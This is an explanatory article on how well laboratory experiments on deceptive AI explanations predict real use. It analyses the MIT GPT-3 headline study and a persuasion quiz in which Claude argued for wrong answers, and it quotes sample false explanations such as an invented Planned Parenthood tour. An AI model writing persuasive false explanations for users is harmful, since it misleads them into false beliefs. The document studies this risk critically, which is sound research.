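# How well laboratory experiments on deceptive AI explanations predict real use

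## What these experiments measure and what ecological validity means

A deceptive explanation is AI-written text that argues for a false claim or against a true one, whether or not the system intends to mislead anyone. Examples include a reason a chatbot invents for a wrong answer and a false argument it writes at a propagandist's request. An honest explanation argues for the correct verdict. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write fluent reasons for almost anything, and researchers have run experiments to measure how readily people accept deceptive explanations.

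Most of these experiments take place online with paid participants. In the usual trial, a participant reads a claim, often a news headline, and rates how likely it is to be true. The AI's verdict then appears with an explanation ("This is FALSE because..."), and the participant rates the claim again before moving on to the next one. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues followed this pattern in an experiment at MIT, reported in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (2025). An earlier version of their paper, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), contains a typical item, a false headline saying that Planned Parenthood, an American provider of reproductive health care, had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza" on April 2. The AI's honest explanation was that the organization had said nothing about such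 an event. In the deceptive explanation, the AI called the headline true and described a nationwide bus tour with a stop in Raleigh.

Other experimenters skip the first rating and compare participants with a group that had no AI, or replace the single block of text with a live chat.

### From raw deference to net shift

The simplest measure is the deference rate, the share of cases in which a person's final answer is the one the AI argued for. An override is a case in which a person sees the AI's answer and gives a different one.

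Deference and override rates both mislead on their own. In an invented example, 30% of people choose a particular wrong answer without help. In a similar group, a deceptive AI argues for that answer, and 45% choose it. The deference rate is 45%, but about 30 of those 45 people in every hundred would have been wrong anyway, so the AI's own contribution is the net shift of 15 percentage points. The override rate of 55% needs the same correction, because many of those people probably knew the answer and did not have to recognize the deception.

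*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports a real experiment with results very close to these numbers. People took a ten-question quiz with two possible answers to each question. Some took it alone. Others chatted with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others, at random. People working alone got 70.2% right and 29.8% wrong. When Claude argued for the wrong answer, accuracy fell to 55.1%, a net shift of 15.1 points. The raw deference rate was 45.7%.

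Raw rates are most misleading when comparing deceptive arguments with honest ones. Quiz takers agreed with Claude 88.6% of the time when it was right, almost twice as often as when it was wrong, but mostly because people tend to know the answers, not because they judged the arguments well. Honest arguments raised accuracy from 70.2% to 82.4%, a net shift of 12.2 points. Deceptive arguments lowered it by slightly more. The deceptive-honest gap is the deceptive shift minus the honest shift, here 2.9 points.

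The 2.9-point gap is too small to be reliable, given standard errors of 2.0 and 2.6 points on the two shifts. The published figures also seem inconsistent. With only two options, following an honest persuader should be the same as answering correctly, yet one figure is 88.6% and the other 82.4%. If the higher figure were the right basis, the honest shift would be 18.4 points and the gap would change sign.

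People's starting beliefs also limit how far an explanation can move them. Honest arguments could correct at most the 29.8% of answers that were wrong at the start, while deceptive ones could spoil the 70.2% that were right. Honest Claude produced about 41% of the largest possible change in accuracy, and deceptive Claude about 22%. Rating scales have the same problem. Someone who rates a false headline 1.5 on a scale from 1 to 5 can lower that rating by only half a point but can raise it by 3.5. So when a paper reports that deceptive explanations persuade more than honest ones, it is worth checking where people's beliefs started.

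### Internal, external and ecological validity

Even if the net shift is sound, it may not hold elsewhere. The standard terms for this distinction come from Campbell and Stanley's 1960s handbook chapter, *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*. Internal validity concerns whether the treatment made the difference in this experiment. Random assignment is the main safeguard, because if chance alone decides who reads the deceptive explanation, differences between the groups are hard to attribute to anything else. External validity concerns which populations, settings, treatments and measurements the effect extends to. Campbell and Stanley warned that features that improve one often harm the other. For example, an experimenter who prepares every explanation in advance knows exactly what each participant read, but participants cannot ask follow-up questions as ordinary chatbot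 users can.

One of their threats to external validity is that a pretest can change how people respond to whatever comes after it, and this applies to the usual trial. A participant who has just rated a headline "probably false" may defend that rating, or may read the AI's text more carefully because they have already thought about the headline. Ordinary users rarely write down their own guess before they ask a chatbot. Researchers can avoid the problem by comparing against a separate group with no AI, but then they cannot tell which individuals changed their minds.

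Ecological validity, as most researchers now use the term, is how closely the conditions and behavior in a study match those of the real situation it is meant to represent. It overlaps with external validity, and some writers treat the two as one. *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment* (2024), a paper on survey experiments, offers a useful way to separate them, which is to hold the people, the treatment and the outcome fixed and consider whether the effect would be the same outside the experiment. Even a perfectly representative sample of adults does not guarantee that it would, because the same person might read the same false explanation quite differently at home, about a question that mattered to them.

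Egon Brunswik, the psychologist who introduced the term "ecological validity" in the 1940s, applied it to cues rather than experiments. Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020) recount in *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems* that he used it for the correlation between a cue that reaches the senses and the object it points to. For instance, the size of an image on the retina is a cue to the size of the thing seen, and its ecological validity is how well it predicts that size in a given environment.

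The older meaning of ecological validity, how well a cue indicates what it is a cue for, is still useful here. A confident explanation is a cue that a claim is correct. In the quiz, Claude argued for right and wrong answers at random, so its recommendation carried almost no information about which answer was right. Chatbots are presumably right much more than half the time on everyday questions, so the same cue deserves more weight in daily use.

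Brunswik called the matching of experiments to life "representative design". Psychologists were careful to sample people but not situations. Brunswik wanted them to sample situations too, by specifying the conditions they meant to generalize to and showing how the experiment represented them. Later writers conflated representative design with ecological validity. Holleman and colleagues complain that researchers now use "ecological validity" to praise or dismiss experiments without saying which real situation they have in mind. Psychologists had a similar dispute at the end of the nineteenth century, when Edward Thorndike studied learning by shutting hungry cats in boxes that opened with a latch. A critic named Mills objected that cats in small enclosures could not act naturally. Thorndike replied that Mills had called the situations unnatural without naming anything concrete that was wrong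 with them.

Research on deceptive AI also tends to discuss ecological validity without fully specifying which features of real use an experiment reproduces. Danry and colleagues concede that their setting may not capture "the complexity of real-world interactions", but do not say which interactions. Liu and colleagues call their chat format ecologically valid because persuasion in life rarely comes in a single message. That is a fair point about one feature, but their quiz takers had not chosen the questions and did not know whether the partner pressing an answer on them was a person or a machine.

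The choice of situation matters. Danry and colleagues open with four: a chatbot giving a false scientific explanation, a misleading video aimed at children, wrong medical advice from an AI, and social media bots posing as ordinary users. No single laboratory trial could match both a person asking about symptoms, who has a lot at stake and may go on to see a doctor, and a person scrolling past a bot's comment, who has asked nothing and may not know that a machine wrote it.

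An experiment can match real use without an authentic-looking screen. *External validity is more than skin deep* (1982), an article on aggression experiments, emphasizes the meaning that participants give to the setting and to their own actions, and treats generalizability as an empirical question. A headline in a plain grey box may work well if people judge it as they would at home. Even a convincing mock news feed may fail if participants see it as a test to get through.

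### What an artificial experiment can establish

In 1983, the psychologist Douglas Mook objected to faulting experiments for being artificial. Mook argued that researchers often don't intend to generalize from the laboratory. They may instead be testing a theory's prediction about what should happen there. An artificial result can also be interesting because it shows what can happen, even if it rarely does. Sometimes artificiality makes a result more convincing. Liu and colleagues warned quiz takers that their partner's input "may or may not be helpful", and a false argument that works despite such a warning would probably also work on some people who weren't warned.

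One sound experiment is enough to settle several claims about deceptive AI. It can establish that a language model can write a false explanation that makes people more likely to believe a false headline. It can also refute a universal claim. Danry and colleagues were writing partly against the belief that explanations always make AI systems more transparent and trustworthy, and a single counterexample, even a contrived one, disproves that belief.

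Other claims depend on how often deceptive explanations mislead people in real use. Examples include the claims that chatbots leave a certain share of their users with false beliefs, that AI-written explanations are shifting public opinion, and that a company should remove explanations from a product because they do more harm than good. Testing these claims requires knowing not only the net shift but also how often the AI argues for something false, how often people read what it writes, and whether they act on it before anything corrects them. If an experimenter makes half of the explanations deceptive, the experiment cannot estimate how often the AI would argue for something false in real use.

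The claim that deceptive explanations persuade more than honest ones falls somewhere in between. *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment* summarizes a framework from Egami and Hartman (2023) that separates generalizing the size of an effect from generalizing its sign. For the claim to hold in ordinary use, the effect must have the same sign as in the laboratory, but its size can differ.

### Level and gap

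A feature of the setting can change how much people defer to the AI overall, the gap between the effects of deceptive and honest explanations, or both. The invented figures below start with a shift of 15 points for deceptive explanations and 12 for honest ones, and then vary how people behave.

| How people respond | Deceptive net shift | Honest net shift | Average | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
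| Starting case | 15 | 12 | 13.5 | +3 |
| They trust everything the AI writes less | 9 | 6 | 7.5 | +3 |
| They resist false arguments more and accept honest ones more | 10 | 17 | 13.5 | −7 |
| They resist false arguments only | 5 | 12 | 8.5 | −7 |

General distrust cuts the harm from deceptive explanations and the benefit of honest ones by six points each. Someone who measured only deference to false claims would see an improvement and miss the lost benefit, while someone who measured only the gap would see no change. So a feature's effect on how much people defer cannot be inferred from its effect on the advantage of deceptive explanations, or vice versa. This applies to each feature that sets these experiments apart from ordinary use: the instructions participants receive, what they gain by being right, whether they may search for an answer, what they know about the AI's reliability, and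 how closely they pay attention.

In the quiz, deference to Claude's false arguments fell by about 1.6 points with each further question, while deference to its honest arguments fell by 0.45 points, a decline that Liu and colleagues could not distinguish from zero. Over ten questions, these declines add up to roughly 14 and 4 points, so a one-question study and a ten-question study could find quite different gaps between deference to false and honest arguments, even with the same people and the same AI. A follow-up with DeepSeek v3 produced a similar pattern.

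Another of their analyses measures only the overall level of deference. After quiz takers had kept a right answer with at least 80% confidence while Claude argued against it, their deference dropped from 72.6% to 60.5%. Because these figures combine honest and deceptive arguments, it is unclear whether the quiz takers became better at spotting false arguments or just deferred less to all arguments.

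## Describing the experiment: the MIT study of deceptive explanations

To judge how far a result carries over to ordinary use, a reader needs to know what participants saw and did in enough detail to compare it with a real situation. The experiment by Danry and colleagues is useful to describe because its main finding is striking (deceptive explanations changed beliefs more than honest ones) and because much of its material is public.

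### What participants did

The 2025 paper focuses mainly on 589 people who rated news headlines. Another 610 rated trivia statements, such as the claim that a cross between a horse and a zebra is called a "hobra". Participants came from Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay, and had to be US citizens fluent in English. The researchers randomly assigned them to rate headlines or trivia, and to see the AI's verdicts with explanations or the verdicts alone ("This is FALSE"). Of the headline raters, 300 saw explanations and 289 saw only verdicts, according to the 2024 version of the paper by Danry and colleagues.

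Each person judged 20 statements in random order. They rated each one before and after the AI's feedback, using a slider from 1 ("Definitely False") to 5 ("Definitely True"). The second slider started at their first rating, so anyone who clicked straight through recorded no change. They also rated how much they knew about the topic. Everyone received both right and wrong feedback, and on average half of it was wrong. They then attempted three puzzles that test whether people question their first answer, and answered six questions about trust in the AI.

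Participants earned a flat $10.82 an hour, and the paper mentions no bonus for accuracy. The only attention check came at the start, and 589 of 596 recruits passed it. At the end, the researchers told participants that "some of the feedback from the AI system was simply deceptive".

### How the researchers made the explanations

GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that preceded ChatGPT, wrote the explanations. The researchers showed it 12 sample explanations from articles by journalists at the fact-checking site PolitiFact, then gave it a headline and had it complete an explanation that began "This is TRUE because..." or "This is FALSE because..." It produced five honest and five deceptive explanations for each of 40 headlines.

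Participants saw only a selection of the explanations. A program ranked them by how closely they matched the headline's meaning and how little they repeated themselves. The researchers then checked the facts and logic of the top-ranked ones, dropped some that failed the factual check, and discarded others at random to roughly balance logically valid and invalid explanations. This left 28 headlines, each with one honest and one deceptive explanation. Danry and colleagues argue that the filter "has no selection bias" because it is automatic, but they did the later checks by hand. The procedure is a reasonable model of a propagandist choosing the best of several drafts, but a poorer model of a chatbot that invents a reason for a wrong answer, because nobody vets that reason before the user reads it.

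Even after this selection, many of the texts are weak by current standards. The full list in the 2024 version by Danry and colleagues includes a false headline saying that former vice president Dick Cheney had been hanged at Guantanamo Bay. GPT-3's supporting explanation described a photo of a dead man in his underwear who was also wearing an orange shirt and black pants. The explanation supporting a false headline about Michelle Obama filing for divorce was a quotation about Hillary Clinton's election prospects. Some of the honest explanations are no better. One gave Barack Obama's 2009 Nobel Peace Prize as the reason the government scientist Anthony Fauci had not won the prize. The experiment therefore compares particular GPT-3 texts, and may reveal little about how the best argument for a false headline would fare against the best argument against it.

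The list has 17 true headlines and 11 false ones, so every finding about false headlines depends on 11 deceptive explanations. One published finding is that participants believed false headlines less when the explanation did not logically support the AI's verdict. It comes from comparing seven invalid explanations with four valid ones. The researchers allowed for variation between headlines in their statistics, but with so few explanations, it is hard to separate the effect of logical validity from the effects of other differences between them.

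The AI text is also old. The paper gives no dates for the data collection, but many of the headlines concern events of spring 2022, such as President Biden's visit to US troops in Poland. The ratings were public by July 2023 in *deceptive-ai*, the online repository of Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues. They call GPT-3 the most advanced language model available at the time, and warn that people could use newer models to write far more persuasive deceptive explanations. That is plausible, but newer models presumably write better honest explanations too, so the gap between deceptive and honest explanations could grow, shrink or stay the same.

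### What an explanation added to a wrong verdict

The experiment's design lets researchers separate the effect of an explanation from the effect of the verdict it comes with. The figures below are averages of participants' final headline ratings, on the scale from 1 to 5. They are sums of coefficients from the paper's main regression.

| Headlines | Right verdict alone | Right verdict, explained | Wrong verdict alone | Wrong verdict, explained |
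| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False | 1.68 | 1.61 | 2.39 | 2.64 |
| True | 3.62 | 3.77 | 2.61 | 2.36 |

When the AI was wrong, adding an explanation raised belief in false headlines by 0.25 points and lowered belief in true ones by the same amount, both small changes on a scale four points wide. Whether the verdict was right or wrong mattered more. Without explanations, people rated false headlines 0.71 points higher after a wrong verdict than after a right one, and true headlines 1.01 points lower. People who saw wrong verdicts alone still rated true headlines slightly above false ones, but those who also saw explanations rated the false headlines higher.

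The published coefficients look larger than the changes in the table. Danry and colleagues report that explanations further increased belief in false headlines (0.32) and further decreased belief in true ones (−0.72). Both numbers are interactions, which measure how much one effect depends on something else. Building up the averages step by step helps show why they differ from the table.

The baseline in the regression is a false headline shown with a right verdict and no explanation, which participants rated 1.68. A wrong verdict without an explanation raises the rating by 0.71, to 2.39. Adding an explanation to a right verdict lowers the baseline rating by 0.07. For a wrong verdict with an explanation, the regression applies both of these changes and adds another 0.32, giving 2.64. The 0.32 is therefore the difference between the effect of an explanation after a wrong verdict (+0.25) and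 after a right one (−0.07), so it includes the benefit of honest explanations as well as the harm from deceptive ones.

The −0.72 is a difference between two differences. On true headlines, an explanation lowered ratings by 0.25 after a wrong verdict and raised them by 0.15 after a right one, a difference of −0.40. The corresponding difference for false headlines is the 0.32 above, and −0.40 minus 0.32 is −0.72. Reading −0.72 as the fall in belief in true headlines overstates that fall almost threefold. The paper's p-values are also for the interactions, and the researchers do not report a test of whether the 0.25-point changes themselves differ reliably from zero.

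A similar misreading affects the paper's claim that people who consider themselves knowledgeable may be more susceptible to deceptive explanations of false headlines, which is based on another interaction, of 0.18. Adding up the relevant coefficients shows that, for each standard deviation increase in self-rated knowledge, belief in false headlines was 0.16 points lower after a wrong verdict alone and 0.05 points lower after a wrong verdict with an explanation. Explanations seem to have removed most of the protection associated with self-rated knowledge, but participants who rated themselves as more knowledgeable did not believe false headlines more than others did.

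### Trivia

For trivia, explanations had no significant added effect. Wrong verdicts were persuasive even without an explanation. Participants rated false trivia 3.48 after an unexplained wrong verdict, compared with 2.29 after an unexplained right one. When the AI explained its wrong verdict, the rating was 3.47. Ratings of true trivia fell further when the AI explained its wrong verdict, from 2.43 to 2.25, but neither of the relevant interactions was statistically significant.

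In their 2024 version, Danry and colleagues suggest that people are less invested in trivia and so accept a verdict without reasons. Participants also said they knew less about the false trivia than about the false headlines (2.25 versus 2.71 out of 5), which is another possible explanation. Both explanations are guesses made after the fact. The 2025 paper keeps the trivia results in its supplementary tables but no longer discusses them, and its abstract covers only headlines.

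Many ordinary questions to a chatbot are about facts that the user has no strong view on, so they are arguably more like the trivia than the political headlines. For such questions, the experiment gives reason to worry about wrong answers in general, but little evidence that a false explanation makes a wrong answer worse.

### Were deceptive explanations more persuasive than honest ones?

The paper's title is based on a different comparison from the one above. It leaves out the people who saw bare verdicts and measures how far participants moved their sliders after each kind of explanation. On false headlines, the average movement was 0.39 points after an honest explanation and 0.68 after a deceptive one. On true headlines, it was 0.54 and 0.94. The differences, 0.29 and 0.40, were statistically significant. Danry and colleagues preregistered the experiment, but they state that they did not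 preregister this analysis, meaning they had not publicly committed to it in advance. A result from an analysis chosen later deserves less confidence, since researchers can often analyze the same data in several ways.

The paper also labels these numbers inconsistently. In the text, 0.40 is the difference for true headlines and 0.29 the difference for false ones, but in the supplementary table, 0.40 is under the heading "Trivia Items" and 0.29 is under "News Headlines". The text is almost certainly right. According to the table's caption, the analysis includes only headlines. The two columns contain 3,664 and 2,336 ratings, which add up to 6,000, or 20 from each of the 300 people who saw explanations of headlines. The 311 people who saw explanations of trivia would have produced 6,220 ratings alone. The 61% to 39% split between the columns also matches the split between the 17 true and 11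 false headlines.

A more serious problem is that the study measured persuasion by absolute change, which counts movement in either direction. If someone reads a bad argument for a false headline and becomes more certain that the headline is false, that counts as persuasion. A net shift would subtract such movement. The appendix reports one net figure, a drop in accuracy of 14 percentage points after participants read deceptive explanations. If those are percentages of the scale's four-point width, the net shift was about 0.56 points, compared with an average absolute change of about 0.84, so some participants must have moved away from the AI's verdict. The paper gives no matching figure for honest explanations, so it doesn't show how the net shifts for deceptive and honest explanations differed, although someone could calculate this from the public ratings.

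Starting beliefs also complicate the comparison. The averages suggest that participants began at about 2 on false headlines, which left deceptive explanations about three times as much room to move them as honest ones. On true headlines they seem to have begun a little above 3, with similar room in either direction. The limits of the scale could therefore more easily explain the extra movement after deceptive explanations for false headlines than for true ones, so the stronger evidence is that the AI reduced belief in true headlines.

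The same team had previously found no overall advantage for deception. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2022), in *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are Just as Convincing as Honest*, reported a smaller experiment with 128 people, 14 headlines and GPT-3 explanations made in much the same way. They scored accuracy from participants' ratings before and after each explanation:

| Headlines | Before | After honest explanation | After deceptive explanation |
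| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True | 53.1% | 83.9% | 41.7% |
| False | 62.7% | 79.3% | 25.8% |

Averaged over true and false headlines, honest explanations raised accuracy by about 24 points and deceptive ones lowered it by about 24. But the effects differed greatly between the two kinds of headline. Honest explanations had the bigger effect on true headlines, and deceptive explanations had the bigger effect on false ones. In both cases, the explanation that called the headline true was more persuasive. In the later experiment, deceptive explanations moved people more on both kinds of headline. The two experiments used different measures and sets of headlines, so their results don't strictly contradict each other. But deceptive explanations had an overall advantage in only one of these two similar experiments, so that advantage is not yet dependable.

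### Other inconsistencies in the published record

One of the remaining minor errors is in the participant counts. In the 2025 paper, 596 people signed up to rate headlines and 589 passed the attention check. In the 2024 version, Danry and colleagues report that 1,192 people passed across both tasks, but the two groups they analyze, of 589 and 610, add up to 1,199, the number they say they recruited. The seven who failed may therefore still be in the data, though seven people could hardly change the results.

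Some trivia items are mislabeled. An illustration in the 2024 version presents the statement that an aircraft's black box is black as true, and an explanation about matte black paint as honest. The list of materials correctly labels that statement false, since the box is bright orange. But the list treats the verdict "TRUE" as honest for the false statement that Bugatti cars are made in Italy. If the Bugatti error carried over into the analysis, it affected one trivia item and none of the headlines.

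The analysis of logical validity has a potentially bigger problem. Danry and colleagues say they restricted it to people who saw explanations, which would give 6,000 headline ratings. The supplementary table lists 11,780, the number for all 589 participants. Either the count is a copying error or the analysis includes 289 people who saw no explanations.

### What participants were told

Before they started, participants learned that this was an MIT research project about their attitudes toward information and AI systems. The paper quotes this notice, the rating questions and the debriefing, but not the task instructions. In the debriefing, the researchers reminded participants that they had been asked to "collaborate with an AI-system", so the instructions may have presented the AI as a partner. Their exact wording could affect how much people deferred to the AI.

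Danry and colleagues list the repository's contents as the headlines and trivia, the explanations, the raw and processed ratings, demographic data and the analysis code. They don't list the survey or its instructions, and neither the list nor the paper mentions a rule on looking things up. Participants were online, so they could presumably have searched for a headline in another tab, but the paper doesn't report whether anyone did or whether the instructions discouraged it. It also doesn't report whether participants knew anything about the AI's accuracy before the debriefing.

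### Comparison with asking an assistant in 2026

Danry and colleagues describe a natural case for comparison in their introduction. A person on social media sees a headline claiming that vaccine production is the leading cause of the climate crisis. The person doubts it, searches online, finds nothing conclusive and asks an AI assistant, which defends the headline in technical language. Still unsure, the person checks the website of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and the assistant disputes the information there. The table compares the experiment with this case, updated to involve a 2026 assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude.

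| | The experiment | A person asking a 2026 assistant about the headline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who starts the exchange | The researchers choose the headline and show the AI's verdict unasked | The person chooses the headline and decides to ask |
| Model | GPT-3, with texts that the researchers selected in advance | A much newer model, writing a fresh answer that nobody has vetted |
| Conversation | One fixed text of a few sentences, with no replies | The person can object, ask for evidence or rephrase the question |
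| Stakes | Flat pay, with no reported bonus for being right | From idle curiosity to a decision about a vaccine |
| Sources | No links to follow, and no published rule on searching | The assistant can often search the web and link to pages, and the person can check elsewhere |
| Consequences | None after the session, which ends with a debriefing | The person may share the headline or act on it, and may never learn that it was false |

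The person in the introduction looks for other sources and argues with the AI, neither of which the experiment measured. It is hard to predict what difference a conversation would have made. A single question about the Cheney photo might have exposed the explanation as nonsense, but a current assistant might answer with a better argument, as the one in the introduction does when the person brings up the health agency's website.

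The experiment more closely resembles an automated fact-checking note attached to a social media post. Such a note is short, appears without being requested and can't answer questions, so the experiment's fixed text is realistic. The experiment also resembles a bot's comment in these respects, though participants knew that their text came from an AI and readers of a bot's comment may not.

Besides their general caveat that real interactions are complex, Danry and colleagues say that they measured only short-term effects and barely explored other formats, such as voice. They note that reactions may vary between cultures and that it is unclear whether deceptive explanations written by people would have the same effects. They want future studies to compare AI models with one another and with human experts, and to interview participants about their reasoning. MIT Media Lab's *Deceptive Reasoning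 by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), the project's web page, adds that the sample consisted mainly of US citizens fluent in English.

The researchers' stated limitations don't include the flat pay, the lack of sources to check, or the fact that half of the AI's feedback was wrong. They suggest using mock social media platforms or news aggregators for a more natural setting. Unless other parts of the design also changed, participants would still judge headlines they had not chosen and earn the same pay whether they were right or wrong.

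## Checking what participants were told and who told them

The MIT researchers asked participants to "collaborate" with the AI, according to the study's debriefing. This request gives people a reason to take the AI seriously before they read anything it wrote, because a university has chosen the system and asked them to work with it. A bot commenting under a news story has no such endorsement.

An introduction can make participants more deferential in two ways. They may want to help the researcher get a good result, or they may assume that a researcher wouldn't give them useless information. Researchers have tested the wish to help many times and mostly found little effect. Those tests provide much less evidence about the effect of assuming that the information is useful.

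### Wanting to help the researcher

Orne (1962), in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, used the term "demand characteristics" for the cues from which participants can infer what the researcher expects of them. These cues can come from campus rumors, the recruitment notice, the instructions or the procedure itself. Orne thought that most participants want the study to succeed, so they work out its hypothesis, often unconsciously, and behave in ways that support it.

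Orne had been looking for a task so pointless that people would refuse to do it. Participants had to hand over their watches and were given a stack of about 2,000 sheets of random digits, each requiring 224 additions. They were still working when the experimenter gave up after five and a half hours. Others had to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces before starting the next one, and they also tended to continue for several hours. When asked about it later, they said it must have been an endurance test or something similar. These were informal trials with three or four people in each group, so they illustrate how compliant participants can be but can't show how common such compliance is.

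One of Orne's examples closely fits the MIT experiment. Orne wrote that if researchers give a test twice with some treatment in between, "even the dullest college student is aware that some change is expected". The MIT participants were asked to rate every headline twice, and some may have felt that leaving the slider where it was meant they weren't doing the task.

This kind of compliance could make deceptive explanations look more persuasive than honest ones. Suppose participants comply by moving their ratings a fifth of the way toward the AI's verdict. Someone who first rates a false headline 2 would then move 0.6 points toward 5 after a deceptive explanation, but only 0.2 points toward 1 after an honest one. On true headlines, where people seem to have started a little above 3, the two movements would be about equal. The comparison between explained and unexplained verdicts is safer,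 because both groups rated every headline twice.

### Assuming that the information is useful

People may also defer without any wish to please. The philosopher Paul Grice observed that people in conversation expect each other to be truthful, relevant, clear and as informative as necessary. Bless, Strack and Schwarz argue in *The informative functions of research procedures* (1992) that participants bring the same expectations to an experiment, and rely on them more than usual because the materials are standardized and they can't ask what the researcher means. They may therefore treat anything on the screen as a clue to what they should do.

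On this account, the second rating is a cue because people rarely ask the same question twice in a conversation. Bless and colleagues point out that a participant who sees the same question again may conclude that the researcher thinks the answer could have changed.

Schwarz, Strack and colleagues (1987), in *Base-rates, representativeness, and the logic of conversation*, showed how much the supposed source of a text can matter. They told 44 German college students that a man called Hans K. came from a group of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. All of the students read the same short description, which said he was careful, uninterested in politics and fond of mathematical puzzles. When the researchers presented the task as a psychological one and credited the description to a psychologist, students put the chance that he was an engineer at 76% on average. When the researchers said that a computer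 had picked the sentences at random from the psychologists' files, the average estimate fell to 40%, much closer to the 30% implied by the group's makeup.

When the researchers presented the task as a statistical one, the students' average estimate was 74% with the computer's selection and 55% with a description by an unspecified researcher, which suggests that they did not simply distrust computers. But this difference could easily be chance (p = 0.10), and each average comes from only 11 people, so the exact sizes are uncertain.

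In a second experiment with 48 American students, Schwarz and colleagues found that people give more weight to whatever the researcher varies. Students who judged two people from the same group relied most on the personal descriptions (average estimate 73%), students who judged one person relied on them less (62%), and students who saw one person with two different group makeups relied on them least (51%). In the MIT experiment, the AI's feedback was the only new thing on the screen between the two ratings, which may have led participants to think they should use it.

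Chatbot users presumably also assume at home that the AI's text is relevant and true, so that assumption alone doesn't make an experiment artificial. In an experiment the researcher also vouches for the text, which does make it artificial.

### What Milgram's experiments add

In the early 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram had an experimenter order people to give what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks to a stranger. In the best-known version, at Yale University, 26 of 40 continued to the highest voltage. The number fell to 19 of 40 when Milgram moved the study to a shabby office building with no visible link to Yale, and to about one in five when the experimenter gave orders by telephone.

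These results support the idea that compliance depends on who is asking and how close they are. They are weak evidence about deceptive explanations, because an online participant has no experimenter in the room and no orders to resist. Milgram also measured what people did, and many obeyed while protesting that it was wrong. A participant in an AI study could likewise move a slider toward the AI's verdict without believing it. A survey some days later that doesn't mention the AI would help distinguish a changed belief from a polite answer.

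### Testing for demand effects online

One way to test Orne's worry is to tell some participants the hypothesis and see whether they help to confirm it. Mummolo and Peterson (2018) did this in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, using five surveys with more than 12,000 people. They repeated five well-known political science experiments, including one on whether people prefer news from outlets that favor their party. They randomly chose which participants in each experiment would receive a hint or a plain statement of the hypothesis.

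Their measure was a difference between two differences:

(treatment − control, among informed people) − (treatment − control, among uninformed people)

If participants were trying to help the researchers, the treatment effect would be larger among those who knew the hypothesis than among those who did not. On average, the difference was indistinguishable from zero. In one survey, Mummolo and Peterson told some people to expect a positive effect and others a negative one, and neither group's responses shifted in the direction it was told to expect.

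The researchers then offered some people a 25-cent bonus for answers that supported the hypothesis. On Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, this raised one treatment effect by 14 percentage points and another by five, though the second increase was only borderline significant. In samples from the survey company Qualtrics, even the bonus made no detectable difference. So some online workers can produce the result a researcher wants, but they don't seem to do it without a bonus.

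A few participants might still guess the hypothesis without help and act on it. To check, Mummolo and Peterson measured how people who had correctly guessed the purpose of one experiment behaved in the next. Treatment effects were six points larger in this group, with a standard error of four. Taken at face value, that would inflate an average effect of 18 points to about 21. This three-point increase is small compared with the 15-point drop in accuracy that deceptive Claude caused in the quiz by Liu and colleagues, but about as large as the 2.9-point gap between the deceptive and honest conditions in the same quiz. Demand effects would distort that gap only if they differed between honest and deceptive arguments.

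One objection is that these participants may have been too inattentive to help the researchers. *Hey participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), a blog post, attributes this reading of the null result to a researcher named Sood. The original data give it some support, since many people could not pick the hypothesis from a list minutes after reading it. Inattention would protect an experiment on deceptive explanations from demand effects, but people who skip the instructions may skip the explanations too.

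### Putting bounds on the effect

In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) estimated how large demand effects could plausibly be, rather than testing only whether they exist. They deliberately told one group of participants that they expected them to do more of something than they normally would, and told another group that they expected them to do less. If these open signals are stronger than any accidental cue in the original study, the behavior people would show without any demand should lie between the two groups' averages.

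De Quidt and colleagues tried this on 11 standard tasks, mostly economic games, with about 19,000 people. Stating an expectation moved the groups apart by 0.13 standard deviations on average. A stronger signal, "You will do us a favor if...", moved them apart by 0.6 standard deviations on average, with a range of 0.23 to 1.06 across tasks. De Quidt and colleagues think even the weaker signal is more informative than the cues in a typical study.

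Bounds on a treatment effect come from comparing groups that received opposite signals. In one task, people pressed two keys alternately for ten minutes, either for no extra pay or for a cent per 100 points. The lowest plausible effect of pay is the difference between paid people who had heard "less" and unpaid people who had heard "more". The highest comes from the opposite pairing. The weak signals gave bounds of 0.67 to 0.75 standard deviations, and the strong ones gave 0.23 to 1.21. Pay increased effort in either case, but the strong signals left the size of the increase very uncertain.

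A rough calculation shows what such bounds could mean for the MIT results. It assumes that the headline ratings had a standard deviation of 1.2 points (an invented figure) and that demand affected them about as much as it affected these economic tasks. In each line of the table, both group averages could then be wrong by up to half the difference that the signals produced.

| MIT result for false headlines | Estimate | Range with weak demand | Range with strong demand |
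| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adding an explanation to a wrong verdict | 0.25 | 0.09 to 0.41 | −0.47 to 0.97 |
| Showing a wrong verdict instead of a right one | 0.71 | 0.55 to 0.87 | −0.01 to 1.43 |

Ordinary, weak experimenter demand would not erase either effect, though it could account for more than half of the explanation's effect. These ranges are also pessimistic, because their ends assume that demand shifted the two groups in opposite directions. That seems unlikely, since participants who saw explanations presumably didn't know that others saw bare verdicts.

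Later work mostly agrees that demand effects are small. In *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024) asked whether an ill-intentioned researcher could use strong signals to manufacture a false result. They tested four classic behavioral comparisons in a laboratory, on Mechanical Turk and on Prolific (the platform the MIT team used), and found that the signals neither eliminated nor reversed any of the effects. In *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (2025), which covers 2,254 people on Prolific, learning the hypothesis changed participants' beliefs about what the study was for, but not how they shared money, judged a moral dilemma or felt about a social group. De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) review the evidence in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* and conclude that the potential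 impact is limited and that good design is normally enough to deal with it.

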